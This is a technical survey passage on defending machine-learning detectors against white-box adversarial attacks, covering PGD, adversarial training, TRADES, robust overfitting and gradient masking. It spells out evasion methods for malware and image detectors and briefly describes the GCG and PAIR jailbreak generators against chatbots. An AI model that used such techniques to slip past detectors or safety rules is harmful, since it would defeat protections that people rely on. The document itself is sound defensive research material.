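# Robust classifier design and adversarial training as defences of detectors against white-box attacks

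## Detectors, informed attackers and what counts as robust

A detector is a classifier whose job is to flag one class of inputs, such as malicious programs or computer-generated images. Detectors built with machine learning pick up the distinction from labelled examples, and they can be very accurate on ordinary inputs while remaining easy to fool. Someone who wants a malicious file to pass can make a few changes to it, choosing them for their effect on the detector, and the file slips through with its behaviour intact. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes the making of one as an evasion attack, which happens after training, when the detector is already at work. (In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker interferes with the training itself.)

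Defenders have two main options. In adversarial training, they train the detector on inputs altered at each step to raise the current model's loss, the number that training minimises. In robust design, they fix the classifier's structure in advance so that even an attacker who knows everything about it gains little.

A detector gives each input a score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold τ. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) write this test for malware as f(φ(P)) ≥ τ. The function φ turns a program P into a list of numbers called features, such as how many sections the file has and how many functions it imports, and f turns that list into a score. Inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. An attacker evades the detector by changing a flagged input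 so that it crosses this boundary.

Two rates describe how well the test works on ordinary inputs. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either. A defender can therefore make a detector impossible to evade by having it flag everything, including all harmless inputs, so a claim of robustness means little without the false positive rate. Where malicious inputs are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of the alarms false.

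The word "detector" also has a second use in this literature. An adversarial-input detector is an add-on that checks whether someone has altered an input to fool another classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of these add-ons. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, one pair of designs could catch 70% of altered images only by also rejecting 40% of unaltered ones. In what follows, "detector" alone means a classifier that identifies content such as malware or generated pictures, not one of these add-ons.

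### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the white-box setting as one where the attacker has the classifier's architecture, its weights and the full details of the defence. If the defence uses randomness at test time, the attacker knows the distribution but not the values drawn. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must rely on the detector's outputs for queries or on a substitute model. The substitute is useful because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model tends to fool another that learned the same task.

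Knowing a model's weights can help an attacker a lot, though how much depends on the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same attack against one CIFAR-10 network using three different sets of weights. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own weights, to 64.2% when it used those of an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when it used those of a copy trained only on clean images. A defender who ran only the last test would have concluded that the network was nearly immune to the attack.

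White-box testing is the stricter standard because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. A defence that withstands white-box attackers therefore also withstands black-box ones, and it does not depend on keeping the model's weights secret.

Knowing the defence helps an attacker only if the attack uses that knowledge. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, although the original evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but a defence may survive testing only because the tester did not try the right attack.

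### What the attacker may change

For images, the usual rule is that the altered picture must look the same as the original. Researchers approximate this with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they allow in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The two norms permit different attacks. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Under that budget, the attacker can change all 3,072 values in the image by a little over two steps each, or change a single value by half its range. A detector that resists one of these attacks does not necessarily resist the other.

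The size of the budget, ε, is partly a matter of convention, and the convention is less established outside images. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) use tabular datasets, including ones for malware prediction and fraud detection, and remark that earlier work, as far as they know, chose ε arbitrarily for each dataset. They instead search for the ε at which attacks succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary random forest (a vote among many decision trees) classifies correctly. This makes the choice repeatable but does not tie ε to what a real fraudster can do.

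Limiting the attacker to small changes makes little sense for malware, because the victim never looks at the bytes of the file. A heavily modified program is as useful to the attacker as a lightly modified one, provided that it still steals the passwords or encrypts the disk. Gimenez and colleagues therefore drop ε and list the transformations available to an attacker. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically, but removing a statically imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from a supplier may not have. They define a detector as robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags every program that the attacker can make from it with the allowed transformations, however many are applied. The definition does not require the detector's verdict on harmless programs to stay the same under these transformations, because their authors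 do not want them flagged.

According to the same work, gradient attacks produce a list of features, but for malware there is generally no way to turn that list back into a working program. Attacks on actual binaries are therefore almost always black-box. Treating this as a defence would be rash, because an attacker can still modify the binary directly and keep the changes that lower the detector's score.

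### Why small changes work

Suppose a linear detector has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02. The score is the sum of each feature times its weight, and the detector flags any input that scores above zero. A malicious input scores 0.8. The attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.04 and raises every feature that has a negative weight by 0.04. Each change reduces the score by 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008, so all 1,000 reduce it by 0.8. The input is now on the decision boundary, with a score of zero, and the detector no longer flags it.

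On an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.04 is about ten of the 255 steps. If the sign of each change were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.025. The attack works because the attacker knows the weights and can choose the signs so that all thousand small changes push the score in the same direction.

This reasoning comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If the weights have average size m and there are n features, an ℓ∞ budget of ε shifts the score by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of features while the budget per feature stays fixed, so a detector with ten thousand features and weights of the same size would lose the same 0.8 to changes of only 0.004 per feature. Goodfellow and his colleagues tested the attack on a linear model that told handwritten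 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is numerically large, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

For a linear detector, this one step is the best attack within the ℓ∞ budget. A neural network is nonlinear, so the direction that lowers its score most changes as the input moves, and an attacker has to keep recomputing it.

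### Projected gradient descent

The standard way of doing so is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature, and a white-box attacker can compute it exactly. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a malicious input, raising the loss means making the detector less suspicious.
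3. Move every feature by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any feature has now moved further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the model's weights and y for the true label:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

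On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8, both measured on the 0–255 pixel scale. Seven steps of 2 could cover 14, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region and still have steps left to move along it.

The network described above became less accurate as the attack took more steps. It correctly classified 56.1% of images after a single large step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The same paper reports restarting PGD from 100,000 random points on each of a handful of images and finding that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. It conjectures from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence supports that conjecture for the networks examined, but is weaker for defences in general. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble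 of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced misleading PGD results to the fixed step size and to a loss whose gradient can shrink to nothing when the model is very confident.

AutoAttack combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with another white-box attack (FAB) and a black-box one (Square Attack), and has no settings to tune. It was tested on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it found lower robustness than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

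Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, which is appropriate given what Tramèr and colleagues found about automated testing. Failing AutoAttack is enough to show that a defence is not robust, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested against an adaptive attack designed for it.

### Three accuracies and what a proof adds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change within the budget. Testers cannot try every change, so they run strong attacks and report the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. This estimate can overstate robust accuracy but cannot understate it. The 45.8% above is therefore an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy on those test images, and the true figure may be lower by an amount that the attacks cannot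 show.

Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy on the test set. A certificate is a computed radius around an input within which the decision provably cannot change. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the certificate covers the whole perturbation budget. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and for many defences the gap between the two is wide.

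It makes sense to evaluate a detector separately on malicious and harmless inputs. If attackers only disguise malicious inputs as harmless ones, the relevant metrics are the true positive rate under attack and the false positive rate on unmodified inputs. Overall robust accuracy combines results from both classes, and also counts errors caused by attacks on harmless inputs that no one would mount.

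Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) insist in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and provability, which people often conflate, are logically independent. A network trained on many distorted copies of its data may be hard to fool even though no one can prove it. The same is true of a network after adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each training input that an attack can find but yields no certificate. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, so proving its robustness takes no extra work, but that distance may be so tiny that the classifier is easy to fool.

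A certificate can be valid but cover a radius too small to be useful, as the thousand-feature detector shows. Its ℓ∞ certified radius is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum is 20. The input that scored 0.8 gets a radius of 0.04, exactly the change that the attacker needed. An input that scores 0.008 gets a radius of 0.0004, a tenth of one colour step.

Proofs also take a lot of computation for most models. For ordinary neural networks, deciding whether any change within ε flips a given decision is NP-complete, and in practice infeasible for large networks. For ensembles of decision trees, Gerlach and colleagues could answer the same question with a general-purpose solver, but the time required rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the score can magnify a change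 in the input, avoid the search because the certificate follows from the gap between the top two scores, but most networks are not built this way. NIST describes many advances in defending machine learning as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work.

Even a large certified radius shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A malicious file that scores −0.8 on the linear detector also has a certified radius of 0.04, which guarantees that the detector will still miss it after any change within that radius. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only correct decisions. A certificate also does not cover changes outside its threat model, so a radius in ℓ∞ offers little protection against a malware author who can append a megabyte of harmless code.

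### Robust by design and "intrinsic robustness"

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) defines intrinsic robustness as the best robustness that any classifier in a stated set can reach on a given distribution of inputs. It is a property of the task, so a detector that is robust by design is not "intrinsically robust" in this technical sense. Low intrinsic robustness would mean that no design in the set could succeed, but a high value does not show how to build a robust classifier.

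Every imperfect classifier has an error region, the inputs it gets wrong, and an attacker succeeds on any input within ε of that region. The limit on robustness therefore depends on how few inputs can lie that close to an error region of a given size. Earlier estimates of this limit ignored the labels, so they allowed error regions full of unambiguous inputs that no sensible classifier would get wrong. In their estimate, Zhang and Evans consider only regions with a certain amount of ambiguity, which they measure by how much human annotators disagreed about the images.

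For CIFAR-10 classifiers with at least 8% clean error, the estimated limit on robustness at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 82%. An estimate that ignores labels is about 90%. The best model at the time reached 66%. An earlier paper, *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), also found a large gap between theoretical limits and achieved robustness, for ℓ2 changes on two image benchmarks.

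The 82% limit is uncertain because the method searches greedily for the error region with the fewest inputs near it. If it misses a better region, the true limit is higher. The estimate doesn't cover classifiers with less than 8% clean error, and there may be no trainable network that can reach 82%. The estimate suggests that ambiguous pictures account for part of the shortfall from 100%, and that in 2021 better training or better design could still have closed much of the rest. Malware would need a new calculation with a different notion of distance, because this one assumes an attacker who can move an input only as far as ε.

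## Adversarial training

PGD finds altered inputs that a network gets wrong. In adversarial training, the defender runs such an attack against their own network all the way through training, and trains the network to give the altered inputs their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an input, y its label, L the loss, S the set of changes that the threat model allows, and E the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ that makes the loss on x as large as possible, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this largest loss small on average. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

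### One training step

1. Take a batch of labelled inputs, for example 128 images.
2. Run PGD on each input against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.
4. Hold the altered inputs fixed, compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Throw the altered inputs away and take the next batch. The weights have changed, so the old attacks are out of date.

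Suppose the linear detector with 1,000 features uses the logistic loss, which is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a malicious input with score s. The malicious input that scored 0.8 has a loss of 0.37. The attack with ε = 0.04 lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.04 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.04, which brings the score down to zero and raises the loss to 0.69. When the defender updates the weights on this altered input, the 0.04 shifts pull every weight towards zero by 0.02 times the learning rate (the size of the training step). Smaller weights limit the attack, because it can lower a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

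Neural networks have no such simple formula, and it isn't obvious that step 4 works for them. The defender wants to lower the worst loss, but the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem allows the defender to ignore this change, because a step down the gradient taken at the worst δ also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and networks trained with PGD have neither. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their training runs, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

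The network also has to be large enough, because a boundary that keeps a whole box of altered images on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the original images. Some of the small networks in the same experiments could learn to classify clean digits but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. A detector that failed this way would flag everything or nothing.

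For a detector, the defender can adapt step 2 to the threat model. If attackers only disguise malicious inputs as harmless ones, the defender needs to attack only the malicious inputs in the batch.

### Why there is no guarantee

Mądry and colleagues note that if the value of their formula is close to zero, no allowed attack can fool the network. This guarantee requires the exact maximum loss, which nobody can compute for a large network. PGD returns one point inside the budget, where the loss is at most the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note.

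PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a detector that withstands it may still be vulnerable. Suppose PGD can only raise the loss on a malicious file to 0.3. With the logistic loss, a file crosses the threshold at 0.69, so the detector still flags the version PGD produced. Another version within the budget may have a loss of 2, and the detector would miss it. Random restarts make PGD less likely to overlook such a version, but an ℓ∞ budget on a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners alone, and Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist.

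A second problem is that training can lower the loss that the attack finds either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail while the network is still vulnerable. I think this matters more in practice than missed corners would suggest.

Mądry and colleagues tried replacing PGD with a single large gradient step during training. At large perturbation budgets, the network fitted the narrow set of altered images that the one-step attack produces. It did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD.

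### TRADES and the weight on stability

The formula above has no separate term for clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) add one in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. An attacker can succeed on an input either because the classifier already gets it wrong, or because the classifier gets it right but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary. Robust error is therefore the sum of the ordinary error and the error from the second case, which they call "boundary error".

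"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example where minimising error on clean inputs conflicts with minimising robust error. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels everything positive has an error of 50% with or without an attacker, so choosing by robust error alone would favour this useless classifier.

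Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output and β (which they write as 1/λ) is a weight that the defender chooses. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second measures how far an attacker can move the output away from what it was on the clean input. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this second term as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

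Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a 90% probability of being malicious, and an attack lowers this to 60%. The first term, the loss on the clean file, is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the KL divergence is 0.31. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.42. With β = 6, the weighted KL divergence rises to 1.87, about 95% of the total, so training mostly makes predictions more stable under attack and allows more errors on clean files.

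TRADES adds a little random noise to x before starting the inner PGD attack. Without the noise, the attack would start at x′ = x, where the two outputs are identical. The second term is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

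| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robustness by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.

The second term does not use the label, so a defender can also compute it on unlabelled inputs, which are usually easier to collect. For the same reason, it adds no penalty when the detector confidently misses a malicious file and still misses it under attack. The term also penalises score changes on harmless inputs, which is unnecessary if attackers only modify malicious ones. In that case, the defender can apply the term to malicious inputs alone.

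TRADES can also make an attack fail without making the network robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), some runs had far higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, while others with the same settings but different random seeds did not. Most of the difference came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does, so the gradients in those runs were misleading. A defender who tests one run with PGD and then retrains the detector on new data cannot assume that the new version is as robust as the old one.

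### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training greatly reduces a classifier's accuracy under attack, whereas longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack during training. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then dropped to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

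The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights and several ways of distorting or blending the training images, but none of these alone did better than stopping early.

This changed how people read earlier progress. The TRADES paper had reported 56.6% under PGD, well above the 47% it gave for the older method. But TRADES itself fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let it train to the end, and the older method reached 56.8% when they stopped it at its peak. Much of the apparent advantage had come from when the training stopped. (Rice and colleagues picked these peaks using the test images, which flatters the figures slightly. A defender has to pick the stopping point on separate validation data.)

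Extra unlabelled data was the only remedy tested that sometimes improved on early stopping, though results varied widely from one training epoch to the next. Later work built on this result by using image generators to produce the extra data.

### Generated images and the scaling study

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a network that sees them hundreds of times can memorise them. An image generator can supply millions of new ones. The most thorough study of how far this goes is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, attacking each image with ten steps of PGD, and fitted a formula to the results. For images of perfect quality, it is

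loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants that they estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become. Worse images raise E and also reduce the benefit of adding more of them.

The formula suggested that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for the amount of data. With the same computing budget as the previous record, a network less than a third of the size scored about one point higher. The largest run used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous robustness record. A smaller run that used no real images reached 71.7%, so the generated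 images were good enough to replace the real ones.

The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, a billion times the compute of the record run, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The details of this forecast deserve little trust because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes the same kind of network and training method throughout. It still suggests that more computing power alone won't close the gap.

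To find out why the curve levels off, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the altered picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had in effect changed the picture to show a different object. If people would label all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked set is about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

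The result comes from only three colleagues, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. It still casts doubt on the budget of 8/255, because some changes of that size alter what the picture shows, and a classifier that keeps the old label is then wrong.

Malware and fraud teams can't apply this method directly because it depends on a generator that produces realistic examples with reliable labels. For malware, the generated programs would also have to run.

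### Results since the scaling study

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the record without any further training. Their method starts from the idea that adversarial training weakens the features an attacker exploits but doesn't remove them, and that small variations around a feature's average value carry little information about the label. They take a finished network and add a filter before each activation function (the nonlinear step between layers). The filter works on each internal feature a, whose average over the training set is μ and whose standard deviation is σ:

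- if a is within α·σ of μ, replace it with μ;
- otherwise, leave it unchanged.

An attacker's changes to a feature within this band have no effect downstream. The defender chooses α by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the most robustness without losing clean accuracy.

Adding the filter to the network from the scaling study raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, lists the combined system as the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The listed models date from 2018 to 2024, and the top result is from 2024. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on four benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

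| Benchmark and budget | Average of the models Bunzel lists | Best model before MeanSparse | Same model with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.4% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 76.4% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32.1% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 46.7% | 59.6% | 62.1% |

The gains from MeanSparse need more scrutiny than those from longer training. Inside the band, the filter's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find a direction of attack through that feature. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which gives some protection against overestimating robustness, but an adaptive attacker would substitute a smoother function for the filter when computing the gradient. This doubt doesn't apply to the unfiltered network's 73.71%.

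The measured benefit of a defence can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that rescales a network's internal features and is trained along with the network. On CIFAR-10, the module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack. Two older modules in the same comparison raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. These networks are far smaller than the record-holders, so their accuracies are not comparable with those in the table above.

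### Changes that the training left out

Adversarial training protects against the perturbations in the set S, but often gives little protection against others. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The network stayed accurate against attacks with smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack budget exceeded 0.3.

Switching to another norm has a similar effect because it allows changes that were absent from training. For example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change 100 colour values by about 13 steps each on the 0–255 scale, while training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 changes no value by more than 8 steps.

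The obvious response is to include more kinds of change in S. At each training step, the defender runs one attack per norm and trains on whichever altered input has the highest loss. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on how well defences hold up across many attacks. A 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness across attacks had been improving, but accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could pick the worst attack for each model. Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

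A detector should be judged by its worst-case detection rate. If it catches 80% of malicious files under one attack, 70% under another and 15% under a third, its average is 55%, but an informed attacker will use the third and get 85% of the files through.

Since no defender can list every attack in advance, Dai and colleagues later proposed continual robust training, in which the defender trains the existing model on each new attack while trying to preserve its resistance to the old ones. According to Talluri, this helped models keep their earlier robustness in the group's tests on more than 100 combinations of attacks. However, all the attacks came from a fixed list, and the method doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that have yet to appear. It suits an anti-malware vendor, who already ships regular updates, better than someone who can't update a detector after deploying it. Even the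 vendor's customers remain exposed to a new attack until the update arrives.

### The cost of the inner attack

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much compute. A rough count gives nearly the same figure. If one pass of a batch through the network takes one unit of compute, and computing gradients takes about one unit for the inputs and one for the weights, an ordinary training step takes three units. In TRADES, each of the ten attack steps takes two units, since it needs no gradients for the weights, and the update on both clean and altered inputs takes six, for a total of 26. Attacking in three norms instead of one would raise the total to 66, or 22 times the compute of ordinary training.

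Faster inner attacks can remove most of the extra computation that adversarial training requires. Zhang and colleagues mention two methods that train TRADES networks with almost no more computation than ordinary training. One-step attacks need even less, and later versions avoid the complete failure that Mądry and colleagues saw. But Rice and colleagues found that a fast one-step method also suffers from robust overfitting, and its inventors had reported a separate problem, catastrophic overfitting, in which resistance to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during training. A defender who trains with a fast attack should therefore keep testing with one that uses more computation.

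Adversarial training adds computation only during training, so a deployed detector runs as fast as any other network of its size. Defenders can also make the detector faster by using a smaller network and training it more. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation, which is worthwhile for a scanner that checks millions of files a day.

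### Programs and text

PGD works on images because any small change to the pixel values gives another image. A program with slightly altered bytes may not run, and a word such as "free" can't be changed by 0.04 as a pixel value can. For programs and text, the defender needs a different way to carry out step 2.

Adversarial training for malware detectors can alter a program's list of features instead of the program itself. This is fast and lets the defender use gradients, but some of the training then goes into resisting feature lists that match no working program, which may increase false alarms. Allowing only small changes to each feature list also leaves out real attacks, such as adding fifty sections to a file.

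The other option is a generator that edits the program itself. It applies a transformation known to preserve behaviour, recomputes the features, keeps the edit if the detector's score falls, and repeats. Every altered file it produces is a real threat. But the search is slower than PGD, and if the attacker can apply any number of transformations, the generator always has to stop before the attacker would, so the loss it finds may be far below the true maximum.

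Automatic attack generators also exist for text, though people built the best-known ones to break chatbots' safety rules. Talluri's review describes GCG, which uses gradients to choose tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to a prompt, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt and succeeds 60–80% of the time after about 20 queries. Automatic attacks on text are therefore feasible, but these results don't show that a detector trained on such attacks would resist a new generator. Training would also be slower, because 20 rounds of rewriting by a language model for every training example would take far more computation than ten steps of PGD on an image.

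Rewriting can also change what a text means. If the new version of a harmful message is no longer harmful, its old label is wrong, and training on it teaches the detector to flag harmless messages. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs of the same problem in their training images, even though the perturbation budget was supposed to prevent it. Text has no comparable budget, so a person or another model has to check that each rewritten message still fits its label.

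## Defences that hide the gradient without moving the boundary

A detector can withstand PGD for two reasons. Either its decision boundary lies beyond the attacker's budget, so no allowed change crosses it, or the boundary is within reach but the gradient doesn't point towards it. The detector is robust only in the first case. In the second, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains, successful changes still exist but are harder to find. The failed attack looks the same in both cases, so every claim of robust design depends on telling them apart.

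Researchers call the second case gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. Masking can also develop by accident during training, as it did in some TRADES runs.

### A staircase in one dimension

Suppose a malware detector uses a single feature x, between 0 and 1, and flags any file that scores 0.5 or more. In one version the score is x itself, and in the other it is x rounded down to the nearest tenth. Both versions have their decision boundary at x = 0.5, so they agree on every file.

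A malicious file has x = 0.57, and the attacker can change x by up to 0.1. The smooth version has a gradient of 1, so PGD lowers x to 0.47, which the detector misses. The rounded version's score stays at 0.5 for every x from 0.5 up to 0.6, so its gradient there is zero and PGD never changes x. A tester would count the file as robustly detected, even though x = 0.47 evades this version too.

A few random restarts of PGD would probably expose the problem, because 15% of the allowed range, 0.47 to 0.67, lies below 0.5. With thousands of features, random starts are much less likely to land on an error.

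An informed attacker can compute the gradient from the unrounded score and test the result on the real detector. Athalye and colleagues generalised this idea with an attack that runs the defence unchanged but computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the part that blocks them.

A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A failed gradient attack on a tree-based detector is therefore not evidence that the detector is robust. Attacks on real malware rarely use gradients, so masking them offers little protection, although the steps do hide small improvements from an attacker who can see only the detector's score.

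### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of hidden gradients. One is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, as on the staircase. Thermometer encoding, a defence for images, shatters gradients by turning each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slightly different value usually gives the same row. Even a step that leaves its input unchanged can shatter gradients. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined applied log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes the computed gradients numerically unstable. They broke the defence by removing this function.

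Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness when classifying, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient that is correct for one random draw may then be misleading for the next. An attacker can recover a useful direction by averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT).

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence processes an input through many rounds before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by a factor for each round. A hundred factors of 0.8 shrink the gradient to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its size, and a hundred factors of 1.2 enlarge it about 80 million times. PixelDefend, which repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more typical of the training data, has this problem.

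Newer defences can hide the gradient in several ways at once. Diffusion purification, for example, uses an image generator to clean an input through many random steps. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the defence's apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

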